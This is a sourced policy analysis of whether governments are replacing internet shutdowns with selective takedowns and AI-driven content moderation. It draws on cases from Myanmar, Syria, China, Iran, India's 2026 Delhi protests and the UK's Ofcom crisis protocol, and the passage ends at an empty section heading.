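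The study with the most convincing design is from Myanmar, where the military ordered operators to block mobile data nationwide six weeks after the coup of February 2021. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control* uses a model of radio signals to estimate how many people in each township had mobile internet, then compares changes in well-connected and poorly connected townships. Protests fell by about 25 percent overall, and by a further 8 to 9 percent for every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, as expected if the shutdown suppressed protest. Armed clashes and attacks on civilians did not change.

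This comparison avoids part of the problem in the other studies, because the order applied to the whole country, not just to townships where the military expected trouble. Some of the problem remains, because well-connected townships are mostly urban and the army's crackdown may have become harsher in cities during the same weeks.

Fertig also found that later shutdowns in Myanmar no longer had a significant effect on protest. By then the military was arresting people for what they posted, its supporters had filled Facebook with propaganda and threats, and political posts had become a smaller share of the total. Fertig attributes this mainly to self-censorship. In other words, control over what people dared to post had made shutdowns largely redundant as a way of stopping demonstrations. The military kept imposing them anyway, although the substitution hypothesis predicts that a government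 will give up shutdowns under this condition.

### When the state keeps the network on

A shutdown also deprives the government of information about its opponents. The political scientist Anita Gohdes has studied this trade-off in the Syrian civil war. In a 2015 study that Fiedler summarises, she found that killings rose sharply while the government had the national network switched off. She interprets this to mean that the cuts gave government forces a temporary advantage because their opponents could not coordinate or warn each other.

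In *Repression Technology* (2020), Gohdes compared the Syrian government's killings in places with different levels of internet access. She used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of these killings into targeted ones, where the victim's identity or activities seem to have been the reason, and indiscriminate ones, such as shelling. A larger share of the killings were targeted where people had better access. This suggests that the state left the network on where it wanted to identify individuals and cut it where it wanted to attack an area. But front lines affected both access and the type of violence, because the government could use police and informers in the districts it held and artillery against the others. Gohdes adjusted for who controlled each area, but such data are imprecise in a war.

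If she is right, surveillance and shutdowns served different purposes in Syria, and a government that became better at one would still have had reasons to use the other.

China provides the best evidence that selective deletion can replace a shutdown. In a 2013 study, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services soon after people wrote them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors left up much harsh criticism of the government and its leaders but deleted posts about protests and other gatherings, even when the posts supported the government. Most deletions happened within a day.

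The researchers could not see posts that software had stopped before publication, so for an experiment published in 2014 they wrote their own posts, submitted them to 100 sites and recorded what happened to each. They also set up a social media site in China to learn what censorship software was available and how companies were supposed to use it. The experiment confirmed the pattern, which depended on human readers because keyword filters held back many posts for review but were poor at picking out the ones about gatherings.

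Shutdowns and deletions of this kind both target people who are trying to gather, but deletion doesn't disrupt payments, deliveries or most conversation. Neither study compared deletion with a shutdown or measured whether fewer people protested. Few governments could copy the system these studies describe. China blocks the main foreign platforms and requires domestic companies to censor for the state. *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (Hakami, Feng and Carbunar, 2025) reviews research that found these companies rely mainly on keyword filtering and have some discretion over the list of words.

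### Iran, Russia and China in 2025 and 2026

Iran still cuts its networks despite having one of the most elaborate filtering systems in the world, which is evidence against the view that fine filtering replaces shutdowns. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes the filtering system in detail. The system intercepts requests for the addresses of banned sites and answers with the address of a block page. It also inspects the opening data of each connection and breaks the connection if it finds a forbidden name. The authorities nevertheless imposed major nationwide disruptions in 2019, 2022 and 2025, and two more in the first two months of 2026.

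Iran restricted the internet in a different way in 2019, 2022 and 2025. In November 2019, operators withdrew the routes that connect Iran to other networks, and the country was almost entirely offline for about six days. In September 2022, the authorities switched off mobile networks at night for about two weeks but kept fixed lines on, which limited the damage to business. During the war with Israel in June 2025, the authorities left the routes in place but filtered traffic at the national gateway so severely that international traffic fell by about 90 percent.

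Protests broke out across Iran at the end of December 2025. From 29 December, people in Tehran and several provincial cities reported local outages, very slow connections and failing VPNs, the services that disguise where traffic is going. On the evening of 8 January, traffic fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. The authorities at first also cut domestic services, landlines and the special SIM cards that give favoured users unfiltered access. Yet about 98 percent of the country's main address space remained visible to the rest of the internet, because Iran had produced what was, for users, a full shutdown by filtering traffic at the edge of its network.

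The near-total cut lasted until about 18 January. From 26 January, Iran blocked everything except a list of approved sites and services, whereas ordinary filtering blocks only what is on a banned list. The approved list included Google Search, Gmail, app stores, GitHub and ChatGPT. WhatsApp, which had generally worked before the shutdown, was blocked. Traffic returned to only about a quarter of its earlier level. Under a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants could get international access if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed address for their connection and signed a promise not to misuse it.

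On 28 February, during American and Israeli military operations, Iran was again cut off from the internet almost completely, and it was still cut off in early March. Aceto and colleagues rely mostly on measurements from outside the country and on user reports, so the overall course of events is well supported, but details of who kept access are less certain.

In Iran, better filtering has changed how the state carries out shutdowns. By exempting banks, officials and approved businesses, a government can keep everyone else offline for longer with less harm to itself. The substitution and addition hypotheses both miss this possibility because they treat filtering and shutdowns as separate tools.

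Russia has also adopted more selective controls. In 2023 its internet regulator's technical centre launched Oculus, a machine-learning system that searches images and video for banned material. The state has also required operators to install equipment that lets the regulator slow or block particular services. Access Now still recorded 19 shutdowns in Russia in 2025, when regional authorities repeatedly cut mobile internet, citing the danger of Ukrainian drones. That autumn the government published a list of domestic services that operators should keep running during these cuts. Drones may use mobile networks to navigate, and deleting posts would not prevent that, so these shutdowns are weak evidence of how Russia would respond to protests.

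China fits the substitution hypothesis best. During the protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, censors deleted videos and posts while the national network stayed on. An important exception came after deadly riots in Urumqi in July 2009, when the authorities cut the surrounding region of Xinjiang off from most of the internet for about ten months, even though national filtering was already well established. Local cuts in China are hard to detect from abroad, so the absence of reports is only moderate evidence that they are rare.

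AI is now reducing the labour that this system requires. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of about 133,000 examples, assembled to help a large language model flag sensitive content, including complaints about pollution, fraud and labour disputes. A language model can recognise satire or indirect references that contain no forbidden word, which the keyword filters of 2014 missed. The leak shows that somebody was building such a tool, but not which platforms used it or how well it worked.

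### Cheaper controls and more frequent use

The economic argument for substitution is that buyers switch when a cheaper way of getting the same result appears. But a lower price also attracts people who previously bought nothing. Similarly, a government that would never cut off a city's internet over a minor protest may be willing to have a few hundred posts removed.

Suppose a government faces ten episodes of unrest a year. A shutdown harms it by 100 units through lost trade and public anger, and a filtering order harms it by 5. Suppressing communication benefits it by 150 units in two of the episodes, by 20 in six, and not at all in the other two. If the government can only shut down the network, it does so in two episodes. If it can also use a filter that works as well as a shutdown, it filters in eight episodes and never shuts down the network.

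Now suppose that in one of the two serious episodes the protesters organise through encrypted messages, so the filter achieves only a third of the effect. In that episode, filtering is worth 50 minus 5, or 45, while a shutdown is worth 150 minus 100, or 50. The government therefore cuts the network once and filters seven times. Shutdowns fall from two to one, as the substitution hypothesis predicts, but the government now restricts communication in eight episodes instead of two.

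The numbers are invented, but Iran's nightly mobile cuts in 2022 followed the same logic. They cost less than the 2019 blackout because fixed lines kept working, and the authorities were able to repeat them for two weeks, about 100 hours in total.

The encrypted messages in the example are also the main reason to expect shutdowns to survive. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot filter its content. With live video, censors who delete most posts within a day are too late if thousands of people have watched a shooting as it happened and are already in the street. Software can shorten that delay on public platforms, so the argument from live video will weaken as AI improves, but the argument from encryption will hold unless governments can require scanning on people's phones.

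Events in Myanmar followed the order this reply predicts. According to *Digitally Fueled Civil Resistance and Repression in Myanmar* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2021), the junta first blocked Facebook and Instagram. When people reached them through VPNs and moved to encrypted apps, the junta blocked the VPNs' addresses. Each step only delayed the growth of protest. The junta cut mobile data nationwide after these narrower measures had failed. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, adds that the military was losing the argument online and felt it had few options, since Facebook had banned it altogether.

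A government with influence over platforms has more alternatives to a shutdown. *Internet Shutdowns, Sovereignty, and the Postcolonial State in Africa* (2024) links African governments' use of shutdowns to the vast inequality between large American or Chinese technology companies and poorer states. A small country that cannot get a platform to answer its requests can still order its own telecom operators to cut access. If this is right, better AI moderation would reduce shutdowns mainly in countries whose demands the platforms already take seriously.

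### How far the results apply to elected governments

Some of these findings should hold under any government. Shops lose card payments during a shutdown no matter who ordered it, and new protests need communication in democracies too. Two of the studies, one on Rajasthan and one on violence during shutdowns, are about elected governments in India.

The findings about choosing between tools are harder to apply to democracies. Syria left the network on partly to find people to kill. China can assign thousands of people to delete posts, and no independent court will review the deletions. In a democracy, a platform can refuse or go to court, which makes selective control slower and harder than in China and would favour shutdowns. But courts and opposition parties also make shutdowns harder to impose, and it is hard to say in advance which effect is larger.

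Evidence from India suggests that elections may not push governments from shutdowns toward selective controls, even though voters suffer during a shutdown and can punish those responsible. In *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*, Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis describe growing public support for shutdowns. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, finds that the places where Indian authorities cut access fit a strategy of targeting political opponents. If shutdowns mainly harm people who vote for other parties, the government has less reason to look for a narrower tool.

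Most established democracies have no national shutdowns to replace. If France or the United Kingdom requires platforms to filter content during riots, that is an extra restriction, even if ministers describe it as the moderate alternative to a blackout. India is the democracy where substitution can be tested properly, because it has many shutdowns and the legal means to make platforms act. Its shutdown total fell in 2025, as the hypothesis predicts, but one calmer year could produce the same fall. Tech Policy Press' *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance* reports that police in Delhi combined mobile internet cuts with automated biometric surveillance of protesters in 2026, which looks more like an addition to shutdowns than a replacement for them.

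## India in 2026: shutdowns, takedowns and AI labelling during the same protests

The Indian government faced protests by the same youth movement in July and October 2026. Both times it cut mobile internet around the protest site while Instagram restricted protest posts, often citing legal requests. In October the government also sent platforms instructions about AI-made content and the ranking of posts. Because the government, movement and city were the same in both months, comparing the two is a better way to look for substitution than comparing countries.

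The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) began in early May as a satirical Instagram page, in reaction to a disparaging remark by the Chief Justice of India. By August it had 26.5 million followers, more than any major Indian party, according to Alt News' *Government orders trigger sweeping Instagram censorship days after CJP protest*. The street protests also began in May, over leaked answers to the national entrance exam for medical schools, according to JURIST's *India extends detention-without-charge powers in Delhi amid student protests*. Protesters held a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, the usual protest site in central Delhi, and on 20 July they set out to march to Parliament. They wanted the education minister to resign, and he eventually did.

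In October the CJP returned with opposition parties to demand that the Chief Election Commissioner resign over a revision of the electoral rolls. They say the revision illegally removed 130 million people, a figure given in SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026). SFLC.in, the Software Freedom Law Center, India, is a legal group that keeps public records of shutdowns and removed posts.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Kind of control |
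|---|---|---|
| 17–23 July | Home Ministry issues six orders suspending mobile internet near Jantar Mantar | Local shutdown |
| 22 July | Meta briefly hides the CJP's Instagram page in India, citing a legal request | Takedown order |
| 24–25 July | Home Ministry extends the suspension | Local shutdown |
| By 24 July | Home Ministry's cybercrime centre orders GitHub to remove the code of an offline messaging app | Takedown order |
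| By 27 July | Delhi Police team scans social media and sends removal notices | Takedown order |
| 8 October | IT ministry asks platforms to prioritise official complaints and label synthetic content | Advisory, partly about AI |
| 9–10 October | Home Ministry suspends mobile internet within 4 km for 24 hours | Local shutdown |
| 10 October | Home Ministry adds eight sites, each with a 500-metre radius | Local shutdown |
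| By 18 October | IT ministry asks Meta to review its recommendation system | Advisory about AI |
| 3 November | X notifies users of Delhi Police requests against 42 links | Takedown order |

### The July shutdowns

The count of six orders in seven days comes from SFLC.in's petition against them, reported in Bar and Bench's *PIL before Delhi High Court challenges internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar*. Hindustan Times' *In sixth order, govt extends mobile internet suspension till midnight* (2026) instead counts an order of 24 July, after the petition's period had ended, as the sixth. SabrangIndia's *Jantar Mantar Offline* dates the contested orders to 17, 20, 22 and 23 July. Internet Society Pulse's *Regional shutdown* (2026) says the order of 23 July originally ran from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and that the home secretary extended it four times, finally to midnight on 25 July. If every extension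 counts as an order, there were at least eight.

The government was slow to publish some of these orders, although Indian law requires publication. On 20 July, the day of the march, protesters said that mobile internet had failed by 10 a.m. The Wire's *Telecom companies confirm Delhi internet shutdown order, government yet to publish it* reports that officials at two telecom companies confirmed receiving a government directive and said service returned at about 6 p.m. At that point nobody outside the government knew which authority had issued the directive. SFLC.in also found no public order for a 22 July entry in its shutdown tracker, InternetShutdowns.in.

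The orders covered a radius of 1.5 km, but SabrangIndia reports connection problems at Mandi House, nearly 2 km from the protest. Street vendors could not accept digital payments, and ride-hailing and navigation apps stopped working. The shutdown caused only part of the lost trade. Deccan Chronicle's *Internet Shutdown at Jantar Mantar Till Midnight, Says MHA* reports that on 23 July a traders' association told shops, offices and restaurants in the nearby business district to close by 6:30 p.m., after phone calls from the heads of the municipal council.

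Some protesters got around the shutdown with BitChat, an app that passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth. Internet Society Pulse reports that the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre then ordered GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, to remove the app's code. The government was using a takedown order to reinforce its shutdown, but people who had already installed the app could keep using it. The order mainly made it harder for others to get or improve the app.

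### The advisories and shutdowns of October

InternetShutdowns.in lists an outage on 2 October that affected the operators Jio and Airtel in parts of central Delhi, again without a published order. On 8 October, two days before the planned protest, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) sent its advisory to large platforms. The public account of the advisory comes from unnamed officials quoted by the news agency Press Trust of India in Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026). The ministry asked platforms to prioritise complaints from authorised government bodies about unlawful protest content and to cooperate with the police within the legal deadlines. It also asked them to label synthetic content, particularly content presented as showing current events.

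Delhi Police refused permission for the protest. With the Home Ministry's approval, operators suspended mobile internet from 10 p.m. on 9 October to 10 p.m. on 10 October. The New Indian Express' *CJP protest* (2026) reports that the suspension covered 4 km around Jantar Mantar, while The Pioneer's *Internet services to be suspended in parts of central Delhi* (2026) centres the area on a nearby crossing. Police also had the entrances to 57 metro stations closed, and the railways cancelled trains to Delhi. On the day of the protest, the home secretary approved internet cuts within 500 metres of eight more sites from noon to 10 p.m., according to Hindustan Times' *Not just Jantar Mantar, internet suspended at 8 other locations* (2026).

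The October shutdown, with a radius of 4 km, covered about seven times the area of the one with a radius of 1.5 km.

| Shutdown | Radius | Area | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–25 July | 1.5 km | About 7 square km | About 55 hours |
| 9–10 October | 4 km | About 50 square km | 24 hours |
| 10 October, eight more sites | 0.5 km each | At most 6 square km in total | 10 hours |

The July duration comes from Azim's *Cost of Access*, which takes it from the Internet Society's records. Multiplying area by time gives about 390 square-kilometre-hours for 23–25 July and up to 1,270 for October, roughly three times as much. These figures use the areas on paper; if the July cut reached as far as Mandi House in every direction, it covered about 12 square km instead of 7. Even the October circle covered less than 4 percent of Delhi's territory, although it contained Parliament, the main ministries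 and the central business district.

A week after the protest, the IT ministry asked Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, to make sure its recommendation systems do not show users "only a single or limited set of narratives", according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks Meta to review content recommendation system* (2026). The advisory concerned posts about law and order, and Meta was to report what it had done.

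If feeds are full of protest videos, meeting this request for a wider range of narratives means showing fewer of those videos. Many critics of social media would support more variety, but an outsider could not easily tell a more varied feed from one in which Meta had demoted criticism of the government.

### The case for the restrictions

The police made their fullest argument in an affidavit to the Supreme Court, which was hearing a complaint that the October restrictions had breached its directions. IANS's *Delhi Police defend Metro curbs, internet suspension in SC as proportionate measures* (2026) summarises the affidavit. Police had permitted a one-day protest at Jantar Mantar, from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m., with at most 1,000 people, but it went on for 36 days. The organisers then called a march on Parliament without asking permission or informing the police, and more than 35,000 people gathered.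 The police commissioner told the court that this had led to a serious public order situation.

The commissioner said police had intelligence that people might assemble at Jantar Mantar on 10 October without permission. He argued that police had to balance the right to protest against other residents' right to an ordinary day, and also consider danger to life and property. He apologised unconditionally to the court but denied any deliberate disobedience.

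The central government separately defended the shutdown as temporary, proportionate and necessary to prevent disorder, according to IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026). It asked the Supreme Court to allow such suspensions where they are necessary and lawful. The order supports part of this argument, because it applied only to mobile internet, ended after a day and left most of the city connected. The IT ministry said it issued its advisory because false, manipulated or out-of-context posts about the protests could incite violence.

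Some of this is convincing. Alt News, which is hostile to the restrictions, also describes a 36-day sit-in, so the organisers clearly stayed far beyond their permit. The figure of 35,000 comes from the police, but even a quarter of that crowd would have been well over the limit and hard to manage in narrow streets. Having misjudged that crowd so badly, the police had good reason to prepare for the next one.

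The police argument is weakest where it links the crowd to phones. The crowd of 35,000 seems to be the one that gathered for the march of 20 July, when mobile internet was off for most of the day. The police therefore seem to be justifying one shutdown by citing a crowd that formed during another. They could reply that the crowd would have been larger or more violent with the network on, but nobody can check this without the intelligence they relied on. The argument about false posts is plausible in general, since realistic fake video is now easy to make, but the officials who described the advisory gave no example of a fake that had caused harm at these protests.

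### The removals that SFLC.in recorded

Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Shrinking reach, silent bans* that SFLC.in's Free Speech Tracker recorded 268 restricted posts and 83 restricted accounts on Meta's platforms, X, Reddit and YouTube in the first 29 days of October. Restricted posts cannot be viewed in India. Instagram accounted for 174 of the posts and 59 of the accounts. In all of July, SFLC.in had counted 51 restricted posts on Instagram, Facebook and X combined.

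Those affected were mostly journalists, satirists, activists, opposition politicians and small news outlets. Maktoob Media, an independent outlet, lost two videos analysing the July protest and the police response. Its editor told Alt News that the first disappeared within minutes and that neither contained graphic images. Instagram briefly restricted the account of Arvind Kejriwal, a former chief minister of Delhi. The Hindu, a newspaper, lost a post about a woman injured by pellet guns in Kashmir. Alt News' *Content creators decry Instagram censorship, call restrictions a digital emergency* reports that another video, featuring a nine-year-old boy whom police had allegedly beaten during the July march, had about 2.1 million views when Instagram restricted it two weeks later.

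In October the removals became faster for at least one user. Raghav Trivedi, a journalist with 772,000 followers, told Mehrotra that he had lost eight videos in 48 hours, each within 30 to 35 minutes of posting. A lawyer at SFLC.in said that platforms were now also removing calls to protest.

Instagram usually gave one of two explanations in its notices. Some notices cited a legal request, often under section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, which makes a platform's safe harbour depend on how it responds to official notices. Others said that an "automated system" had acted under the IT Rules. The users Alt News interviewed generally did not learn which authority had objected or what law they had broken, and many found no way to appeal. One creator, Shrishti Khanna, received no notice and learned from her followers that her account was invisible in India.

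Individual entries in this collection are fairly reliable, because users can show a screenshot of the notice and anyone in India can check whether the post is available. SFLC.in attached cases to its letter to Meta, *Representation regarding content moderation practices, account restrictions, and transparency*, and described them as verified. Its evidence of "shadow banning", in which a platform quietly reduces how many people see a post, is weaker. SFLC.in's *Statement on Reports of Shadow Banning* acknowledges that the reasons for the reported drops remain unclear. A post can lose its audience for many reasons, including waning interest in the subject.

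The totals are much less reliable than the entries. Inforrm's *Global Freedom of Expression Columbia University Newsletter 13 August 2026* (2026) describes the tracker as documenting moderation case by case, so it depends on people noticing a restriction and reporting it. Prominent users are more likely to do both. More people probably knew about the tracker in October than in July, which would increase the count even if platforms had removed no more posts. SFLC.in is also suing the government over the July shutdowns, so it is not a neutral observer. Still, the 174 Instagram posts recorded in October are more than three times July's total for three platforms, and publicity alone seems unlikely to explain an increase that large.

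The collection also cannot show what share of all removals were political. *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, or about 30,000 a day. SFLC.in's 268 posts in 29 days are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. The government's press office says that most takedowns in the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children, while SFLC.in found that most of the content removed after the protests was political. Both statements could be true, because scammers do not report removed posts to a digital rights group.

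SFLC.in (2026) reported on 3 November that X had notified it that day of requests from Delhi Police concerning 42 links, including the group's own account and several of its posts. The requests also named the Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital rights group, and an account that documents blocked posts. York (2026) reports in *When the Watchdogs Are Silenced* that the police cited hate speech, safety and alleged defamation of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist organisation. SFLC.in objected that the police had disclosed no court order and had named whole accounts. York argues that such requests threaten the public's ability to know when officials restrict speech. The requests also matter for forecasting, because most removed posts would go uncounted without such groups.

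### Which measures involved AI

Neither the shutdowns nor the order to GitHub involved AI, and the Delhi Police requests may not have either. In July SFLC.in (2026) objected to a police monitoring team that was scanning platforms for "objectionable" posts and sending removal notices, but the team could have done this without AI, by searching for posts and reading them.

Instagram's "automated system" is harder to classify. Officials may send Meta a list of posts that software then blocks in India without human review, which is automation but needs no machine learning. Meta's software may instead search for copies or close variants of a post that officials have already reported. Or a classifier may check new posts against a description of unlawful content, which would clearly be an AI content control.

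The notices are most consistent with the first two possibilities. One, quoted by Alt News, reads, "Our technology found that your post is affected by a request". If Meta's software searches for copies, it misses some. Two satirists reposted a restricted video after a few days, and the new copies stayed up. But Maktoob's video was original work and disappeared within minutes, leaving little time for an official to find it, write a notice and send it. This is some evidence for a classifier, but police watching that account closely could have been just as fast, and only Meta can confirm what happened.

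On 23 July the prime minister, Narendra Modi, posted a video addressing the protesters, and Facebook removed it. SFLC.in attributes the removal to an automated system, and Meta called it an error and soon restored the video. A parliamentary committee nevertheless gave Meta's chief executive three days to apologise and threatened the company's safe harbour, according to Alt News. A senior executive reportedly flew in from the United States to apologise. Maktoob's editor, by contrast, got no reply to his emails. A platform that risks its business when it wrongly removes a government post, but faces no penalty when it wrongly removes a protester's post, has a strong reason to set its software to make the second mistake more often.

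The two October advisories were the state's clearest attempts to direct the use of AI. The first reportedly let platforms choose how to label synthetic content. They could ask users to declare it, which needs no AI, or run detection software on every upload. The second concerned Meta's recommendation system, which uses machine learning, so any change Meta made to it in response would be an AI content control. Both advisories were requests, but a parliamentary committee had threatened Meta's safe harbour a few months earlier, so the company had reason to take them seriously. Neither the ministry nor the platforms have published figures that would show whether labels increased or rankings changed.

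### More removals and a larger shutdown

Delhi's October shutdown covered about seven times the area of July's, even though platforms were by then removing more posts and the IT ministry had begun to give instructions about labels. This is the opposite of what we would expect if content controls were replacing shutdowns there. Shutdowns also continued elsewhere in India. InternetShutdowns.in records one around a university in Punjab in late September and another in Arunachal Pradesh on 2 November, during a strike over a dam project.

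This comparison is not an entirely fair test of the substitution hypothesis. Opposition parties supported the October protest, and the police expected trouble after what had happened in July, so the government may not have considered the two episodes equally severe. Substitution could also take a weaker form, in which a government that can remove posts cuts off a few square kilometres where it would once have cut off a whole city or state. The Delhi shutdowns were far smaller than the one that disconnected about 25 million people in Rajasthan over an exam in 2021. It is impossible to say whether the ministry would have cut off all of Delhi if it had been unable to get platforms to remove posts.

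The timing of the removals is better evidence that the government used takedowns in addition to shutdowns, not in place of them. A shutdown keeps people at the site from coordinating and streaming, and it has no further use once they go home, but many of the removals came later. On 6 August a CJP spokesperson reported that Instagram had restricted two of his posts from June, one about his arrival at a protest in Bengaluru and the other about police clearance for the July protest. A shutdown could not have singled out those posts, and the crowd had left weeks before, so restricting them could not have dispersed it. Because the two controls served different purposes, having one gave the government little reason to give up the other.

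The carry-over hypothesis fits only in part. Removals rose around the same protests that led to shutdowns, and in both cases the authorities often gave their reasons late or not at all. But officials also ordered takedowns when there was no crowd to control. Surya and Usmani report that by early December, SFLC.in had recorded 24 blocking orders linked to a bill on redrawing electoral districts. One of them hid a film critic's satirical post about a regional party's position on the bill. No ministry would shut down a city's internet over such a post. A forecast based on shutdowns alone would miss the content controls that governments use in ordinary political disputes, and so would predict too few.

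It is uncertain how far any of this applies to other democracies. This account includes Delhi because its government used so many controls at once. The case can therefore show that an elected government is able to combine them, but not how often others do. Indian officials also knew their shutdown procedure well, and Meta would find it very hard to give up the Indian market. The two waves were not independent tests, since the police planned for October with July in mind. The police also used mass detentions and closed much of the metro, which makes it hard to tell what effect the internet controls had.

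India's states could provide a better test. They share one national takedown system, but each state's home secretary can order shutdowns. In late July, for example, Bihar's government suspended internet service in Muzaffarpur district and blocked 24 social networking and messaging services there. If takedowns substitute for shutdowns, states whose police use takedown notices most should cut the internet less often than other states facing similar unrest.

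## Responses to unrest in the United Kingdom, France and Nepal

Officials in Delhi had years of practice with both shutdowns and takedown orders. The British and French governments had almost no experience of shutting down networks in response to riots, while Nepal's government had previously blocked individual platforms.

### The United Kingdom after the 2024 riots

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Posts that falsely called him an asylum seeker spread within hours, and over the following week rioters in many towns attacked mosques, police and hotels housing asylum seekers. The government left networks and platforms running and relied on the police and the criminal law. Courts jailed people for rioting and for posts that incited violence. Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 to make platforms protect users from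 illegal content, but its main duties did not apply until March 2025.

Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, then began work on a rule for the next such episode. According to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom told the technology secretary of its plan on 22 October 2024, started work the next day, consulted the public in June 2025 and gave final approval between 21 and 26 May 2026. The House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee also investigated the riots and called for stronger rules, but its report came out in July 2025, after Ofcom had proposed the rule. A Guardian report by Savage (2026), *UK regulator orders social media firms to adopt measures*, nevertheless credits the committee with the idea.

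Ofcom's final decision, *Crisis response protocol* (9 June 2026), defines a crisis as "an extraordinary situation" that seriously threatens public safety in the UK. The threat must also be very likely to result from, or cause, a significant increase in certain kinds of content on a service. The relevant illegal content is terrorism, hate, foreign interference, and harassment, stalking, threats and abuse. Parallel measures cover abusive, hateful and violent content that is harmful to children. A crisis can be local, and an event abroad can trigger one.

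The measures apply to "user-to-user" services, meaning those where people can see what other users post.

| Measure | Services covered | When |
|---|---|---|
| Written internal protocol, with warning indicators, a crisis team and systems for handling a surge | Large services at medium or high risk of the relevant content; smaller ones only at high risk | Prepared in advance, put into action once the provider finds that a crisis is happening or likely |
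| Dedicated channel through which police can reach the provider | Large services at medium or high risk | Once the provider finds that a crisis is happening or likely |
| Recorded analysis of how the protocol worked | The same services as for the protocol | When the crisis ends, or after 90 days if that is sooner |

The provider decides whether there is a crisis on its service. Some respondents to the consultation feared that the measures would let Ofcom or ministers declare an emergency, but Ofcom replied that they give nobody that power. Ministers have one formal route for expressing their view, under section 175 of the Act. A technology secretary who sees a threat to public health, public safety or national security can direct Ofcom to issue a "public statement notice", which requires a platform to say publicly what it is doing about the threat. The platform should take the notice into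 account, but may still conclude that there is no crisis on its service.

The police channel has similar formal limits. Ofcom expects officers to use it for urgent updates, such as warning of a trend that moderators have not yet noticed, and the measure gives the police no power to order a removal. In practice, an officer who describes a trend may well point to particular posts, and a platform that has just told its staff there is a crisis would have little reason to object.

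None of this obliges a platform to use AI. Ofcom's examples of suitable systems are extra moderators, new guidance for them, human reviewers who search viral posts, keyword searches and "other content moderation technology". Ofcom's cost estimates also suggest that it does not expect platforms to build much. Its figures for the protocol, the police channel, staff training and one post-crisis analysis add up to between £14,400 and £47,000 for a large service. That would not pay for a new detection system, although it excludes the time of moderators moved from other work. A platform that already runs classifiers could still lower its removal threshold at almost no cost.

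### What legal force the measures have

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which accompanied the draft measures to Parliament on 18 June, describes them as recommendations that create no new statutory duties. The law treats a provider that follows the relevant recommendations as having complied with the corresponding duty. A provider can protect users in another way if it can show that its method works equally well. Failing to follow the recommendations is not itself an offence, but courts and Ofcom must take them into account where they are relevant.

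For a large company, this carries more weight than ordinary advice because the underlying duties are binding, and Ofcom can fine a company that breaches them up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Writing a protocol is also much easier than proving that some other arrangement is equally good.

The measures mostly avoid lawful speech. Ofcom rejected requests to include misinformation that is neither illegal nor harmful to children, saying that this would go beyond its remit. The parallel measures on content harmful to children do cover some material that adults may lawfully post and read, such as graphic violence, but they are meant to protect children from it, not to remove it for everyone.

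The other qualification is that a provider might put speed before accuracy and remove political speech, religious expression or journalism by mistake. Ofcom recognises this risk and does not recommend the trade-off, but says that in a rare and dangerous situation "a higher risk of false positives is likely to be proportionate". That may be right for a post that gives the address of a hotel and tells people to burn it, but it is harder to accept for video of police conduct during the same riot, which is most valuable while the riot is going on. The public will not learn how many mistakes a platform made, because providers need not publish their post-crisis analyses and only have to send them to Ofcom if it asks.

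### Belfast, June 2026

A knife attack in Belfast seriously injured a man late on 8 June 2026, and violent disorder began on 9 June. Ofcom published its decision on the protocols the same day, but it had completed its final approval two weeks earlier, so it did not design them in response to these events.

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding civil unrest in Belfast*, dated 10 June 2026, described racially motivated violence, arson attacks on homes and vehicles, and attacks on police, some of it apparently incited online. Ofcom reminded platforms that they must act quickly to remove illegal content once they know about it. It said they need not wait for Parliament before adopting the new measures, and that it expected them to "act now to address illegal content". It also said that its job was to check platforms' systems, not to choose posts or accounts for removal.

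Ofcom was urging companies to follow rules that were not yet in force. The existing duties covered the same illegal content, so the legal gap was small. But the letter shows how a regulator can change what platforms do during a riot without issuing an order that anyone could count or challenge in court. When a member of the public asked for a record of why Ofcom had chosen a letter over formal enforcement, Ofcom replied that it had none, because the letter did not rule out other action.

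Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced that the government would lay an update to the Online Safety Act before Parliament the following week. She said platforms would have to "take quicker action to remove illegal content circulating during times of crisis", according to Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk's X not facing action from UK government* (2026). The measures her department laid on 18 June were considerably weaker than the announcement suggested. They were Ofcom's amendments to the codes of practice, which set no deadline for removing content and left the Act itself unchanged.

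A separate review of section 175 may lead to new powers. It was also planned before Belfast, as Narayan told Parliament on 21 May that the government would review the Act's crisis powers (*Internet*, 2026). Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State, re* (2026) summarises a letter of 29 June from Kendall to the Commons committee about what the review might lead to. One aim is to give trustworthy media due prominence on platforms during a crisis, to counter false information. Kendall also said that from 2027 the largest services will have to enforce their terms of service consistently, including their rules on misinformation and hateful content that is not illegal.

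Both plans would affect lawful speech. Under a duty to enforce terms of service, companies would still write their own rules, so a platform that allows misinformation would have no rule against it to enforce. A prominence rule would reach further, because someone would have to decide which news organisations are trustworthy, and platforms would have to change their recommendation systems to rank those organisations' posts above others during a riot. That would be an AI content control required by the state. The rule is still a proposal, and the government has no such power today.

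### Supporters, critics and what is now in force

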